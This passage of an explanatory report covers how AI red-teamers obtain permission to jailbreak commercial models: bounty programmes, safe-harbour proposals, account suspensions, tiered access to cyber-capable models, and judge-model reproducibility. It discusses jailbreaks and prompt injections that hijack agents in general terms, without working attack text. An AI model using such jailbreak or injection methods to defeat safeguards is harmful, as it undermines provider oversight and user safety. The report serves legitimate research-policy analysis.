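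Losing access to a judge model can do more damage than losing access to a target, since one judge may have scored every attack in a paper. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 Turbo missed many more real jailbreaks than GPT-4 did. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo could therefore cut the measured success rate by almost half, even if the attacks and the target stayed the same. Before comparing new results with old ones, a researcher would need to run the new judge on the target's original replies, which is possible only if the first team saved and shared them.

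Experiments are even harder to repeat when a paper gives the model's name without a date. The API name "gpt-4" first pointed to the March 2023 snapshot and later to a June 2023 snapshot, so two teams could use the same name and test different models. If a paper records the exact snapshot, the dates of the queries and the full replies, others can rescore the old answers with a better judge even after the model is retired. That would be enough to correct many of the errors that the 2026 audits found.

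## How researchers get permission to test

Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing. Researchers have four main ways to get permission to attack these companies' models.

| Route | Who qualifies | What it protects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the provider | People the provider selects | Tests the provider commissions | The provider |
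| Researcher access programme | Applicants with an approved project | Access for that project, though not necessarily against a lawsuit | The provider |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or accepted applicants if the programme is private | Tests of the systems and types of flaw on a published list | The provider |
| General safe harbour | Anyone who follows the published rules | Good-faith research on the company's own systems | Ideally not the provider alone |

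### Contracts, access programmes and bounties

The outside red-teamers in OpenAI's network work under contract. According to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI vets applicants, commissions the tests and chooses who works on each one. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. They clearly have permission because OpenAI commissions the work, but OpenAI also chooses what they study.

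In an access programme, the researcher proposes the project. OpenAI has such a programme for work on safety and misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that these kinds of programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, so people could wait indefinitely.

Public bug bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks are out of scope under the May 2026 policy, but Anthropic asks people who find one to report it by email. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that also excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. The injection must work at least half the time, so one that works on a tenth of tries would not qualify, even though an attacker could repeat it until it succeeded.

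Researchers who want to look for jailbreaks usually have to apply to a private programme. OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is permanent and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants get free access to a copy of the guarded model, which they may use only for authorised red teaming.

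Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. A paper like PAIR, which described its method and gave results for each company's models, would need Anthropic's approval before publication.

### What happened to researchers without permission

Longpre and colleagues proposed the general safe harbour to protect people who study models without an invitation. They reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024 and collected cases of suspended accounts. The paper's 23 authors include Chao and Robey, who helped develop PAIR.

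| Developer | Safe harbour | Appeals process | Known suspensions of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and academic model-safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | None found | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | None found | None reported |
| Cohere | None, but its policy allowed adversarial tests if users reported the results | None found | None reported |
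| Google | None | None found | None reported |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes, the most of any |

Researchers reported no suspensions by Meta, which is unsurprising because Llama 2 is open-weight and can be used without an account. That was one reason so much red teaming used Llama models. OpenAI's models were also popular, and the researchers describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

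The paper gives details of only one case, to keep the other researchers anonymous. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, had shown that Midjourney could closely imitate existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

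These cases show that suspensions happen but not how often. Much of the evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues, which left out anyone who had avoided the work for fear of losing an account. Those who did the work reported waiting for others to go first or choosing milder attacks than the ones they considered important. If this is common, published research may underrepresent the most dangerous weaknesses.

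### Protection from lawsuits and protection from suspension

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research. It agrees to treat their tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion, and not to bring claims under the US law against breaking digital locks. It also waives any terms that would forbid the research and, if someone else sues the researchers, says publicly that their work was in good faith.

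In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The protection would cover testing for any output that the usage policy forbids, whereas most existing safe harbours covered only traditional security flaws.

In a *technical safe harbour*, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. The paper sketches how this could work:

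1. Researchers register a project in advance, giving their API key, institution, dates and the forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. If the company's software flags an account, staff check whether its owner has registered.
3. The company compares the flagged requests with the registered plan and checks that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
4. If it suspends the account anyway, the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days.

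A company that makes only the legal promise can still end a study by closing the researcher's account. The technical promise probably protects researchers more in practice. When Henderson and Lemley studied AI terms in 2024, no developer had gone to court to enforce them, whereas four of the seven companies in this review had suspended researchers.

Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. In some countries, knowingly generating certain pictures is a crime, even as a test, so researchers who attack image generators need protection that only a government can give.

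### From the proposal to HackerOne's framework

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the authors thought its scope was still ambiguous. More than 350 people then signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protections.

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Six of the original authors wrote this brief from the same review of seven companies, so it is not independent evidence that nothing had changed. It adds that companies had been uneven in keeping a promise made at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

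Longpre and Appel (2025) followed in March with *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which outlined a larger plan, including legal wording that companies could adopt. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, then announced a standard version of such wording, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

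This is mostly the legal half of the 2024 proposal. None of the three commitments guarantees that a researcher's account will stay open, although a researcher who is exempt from a term could argue that breaking it doesn't justify a suspension.

HackerOne's framework addresses an earlier objection by Longpre and colleagues that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not make this judgment alone and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. Anthropic's public bounty policy still had the "sole discretion" wording in May 2026.

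It is unclear which companies have adopted the framework, as neither HackerOne's announcement nor its guide names any. The announcement ends with a list of HackerOne customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but they may not have adopted the framework. Adopters display a badge on their programme pages. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bounty, the field for the AI safe harbour was blank, as it was for the Anthropic (2026) disclosure programme that the bounty replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when Johnson asked for comment in January.

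The uptake of HackerOne's older safe harbour suggests that programmes may be slow to adopt the AI version. The company introduced its Gold Standard Safe Harbor for ordinary security research in 2022 and now switches it on by default for new programmes. The security-tool maker pwnkit found it on 171 of the 590 programmes (29%) visible to its account in its *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Programmes have to switch on the AI version themselves.

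### Special access to stronger models

A bounty gives researchers permission to attack a model, but they need a different kind of permission to use a model to carry out attacks. In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI now grant this by giving approved users access to models that refuse fewer requests.

Anthropic has separate arrangements for the two purposes. To find weaknesses in its own guards, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme in which researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It also drafted a severity scale, which according to Quartz (2026) it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers four things:

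- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0 overall, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic would have rated a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell software flaw as serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, but would rate the same jailbreak 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak that succeeds in an academic test may therefore be of little interest to the programme.

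Anthropic offers its Mythos models to people who need to do offensive work. According to the company's November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

OpenAI began its equivalent in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and its plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By mid-year, OpenAI had three levels of access.

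| Model and access | Intended work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, open to everyone | Reviewing and fixing code, planning defences |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malicious software |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised red teaming, penetration testing, writing exploits |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation and planned work. OpenAI decides whether to approve them, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users are not allowed to share their access with customers, and the models still refuse some requests.

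OpenAI has since reorganised the scheme, which is part of its Daybreak security programme. In August, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that the scheme had two tiers, with the more advanced model reserved for the higher one. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names the tiers as Blue and Red and the model as GPT-5.6-Cyber. A successor followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the new model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a software directory page, says organisations need both Red membership and further approval to use it.

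### When a study uses several companies' models

A company can authorise tests only of its own systems. This mattered little when researchers sent hand-written messages to a single chatbot, but a study that also uses an attacker model and a judge model depends on other providers too.

Suppose a university team joins Anthropic's Model Safety bounty to look for jailbreaks on biological questions. The team uses an OpenAI model to write the attacks, tests them on Claude, and uses Google's Gemini to judge the replies.

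| Role | Provider | Permission | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Anthropic | Acceptance into the bounty | A test may fall outside the bounty's rules |
| Attacker model | OpenAI | None for this study | The model may refuse, or OpenAI may suspend the account |
| Judge | Google | None for this study | Google may restrict the account over harmful text |

Anthropic's invitation helps with OpenAI's policy, because the safety test is no longer unsolicited. But it does not oblige OpenAI to let its model write attacks about biology. OpenAI's Trusted Access does not cover this work, because it is for cybersecurity. Google's software would receive many detailed answers about dangerous biology, with no sign that Anthropic had approved the study.

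The non-disclosure agreement bars participants from revealing the test questions or any jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, but the attacker model and the judge need both as input. Sending them to OpenAI and Google could break the agreement, so the team would need Anthropic's consent to use these components.

HackerOne's safe harbour might not solve this even if all three companies adopted it. It applies to research on AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. The team is using the OpenAI and Google models as tools rather than testing them, and it is unclear whether that counts as research on those systems.

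The problem is smaller in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access rules allow a team to test someone else's system, such as a shop's assistant for prompt injection, if the owner has explicitly authorised the work and OpenAI has approved the team. If the team wanted to use Claude Fable 5 as the attacker, the shop's consent would make no difference, and the team would have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block red teaming and bug bounty work regardless of who asks.

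Using open-weight components is the simplest way to reduce the number of permissions a team needs. If the team runs Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge on its own computers, no provider can cut off its access to either model, and only the target's owner has to approve each test. But an older attacker may miss weaknesses that a newer one would find, and Llama Guard missed about half of the real jailbreaks in PAIR's comparison of judges. Permission requirements can therefore make a study less accurate by leading teams to choose these models.

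Companies could also agree among themselves. If a report affects another company, GitHub, which hosts software projects, shares the details only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher. A bounty programme could seek a similar commitment from the providers of the attacker model and the judge before a study starts. The commitment would also need to cover account suspensions.

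Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would send reports of a flaw to every developer it affects. This would be useful because many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, and researchers often report a flaw to only one company. But the centre would handle flaws after they are found, so it would not give researchers permission to test.

### Objections to a general safe harbour

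The most serious objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, and that anyone who broke the law, harmed users or failed to report a flaw would lose it.

This works well for the legal promise, since a company can examine the evidence before it decides whether to sue. It works less well for the technical promise, because a later finding of bad faith can't take back dangerous instructions that a criminal has already obtained from a protected account. Registration through a university would deter most impostors, but a registered API key would be more valuable to thieves like GTG-50020, the extortionist who attacked AI companies with stolen keys. Companies could reduce the risk by protecting only the registered topics and excluding the most dangerous ones from general registration. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge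 that the trade-off needs more evidence.

Critics can also object that a voluntary promise depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's response to the early draft shows that researchers can sometimes persuade a company to extend its protection. HackerOne's safe harbour is somewhat harder to abandon, because a company must go through HackerOne's staff to switch it off, but no company has to adopt it.

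Legislation would be more dependable, but it has made little progress in the United States. Since 2022, Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) says that Congress has encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. Disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills regulate developers, and none contains a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

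Another objection is that access favours people with connections. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get into its programmes. They suggest letting universities, non-profit groups or a public body approve researchers instead. Each organisation would vouch for its own people and take responsibility for any misuse. One candidate is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that already shares companies' computing resources with researchers.

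That would reduce companies' power to choose friendly testers, but it would favour members of recognised institutions. The scheme's registration criteria include whether an account is linked to one. Southen, the artist in the paper's only detailed case, is also the only author with no institution listed, and might have needed a sponsor to qualify.
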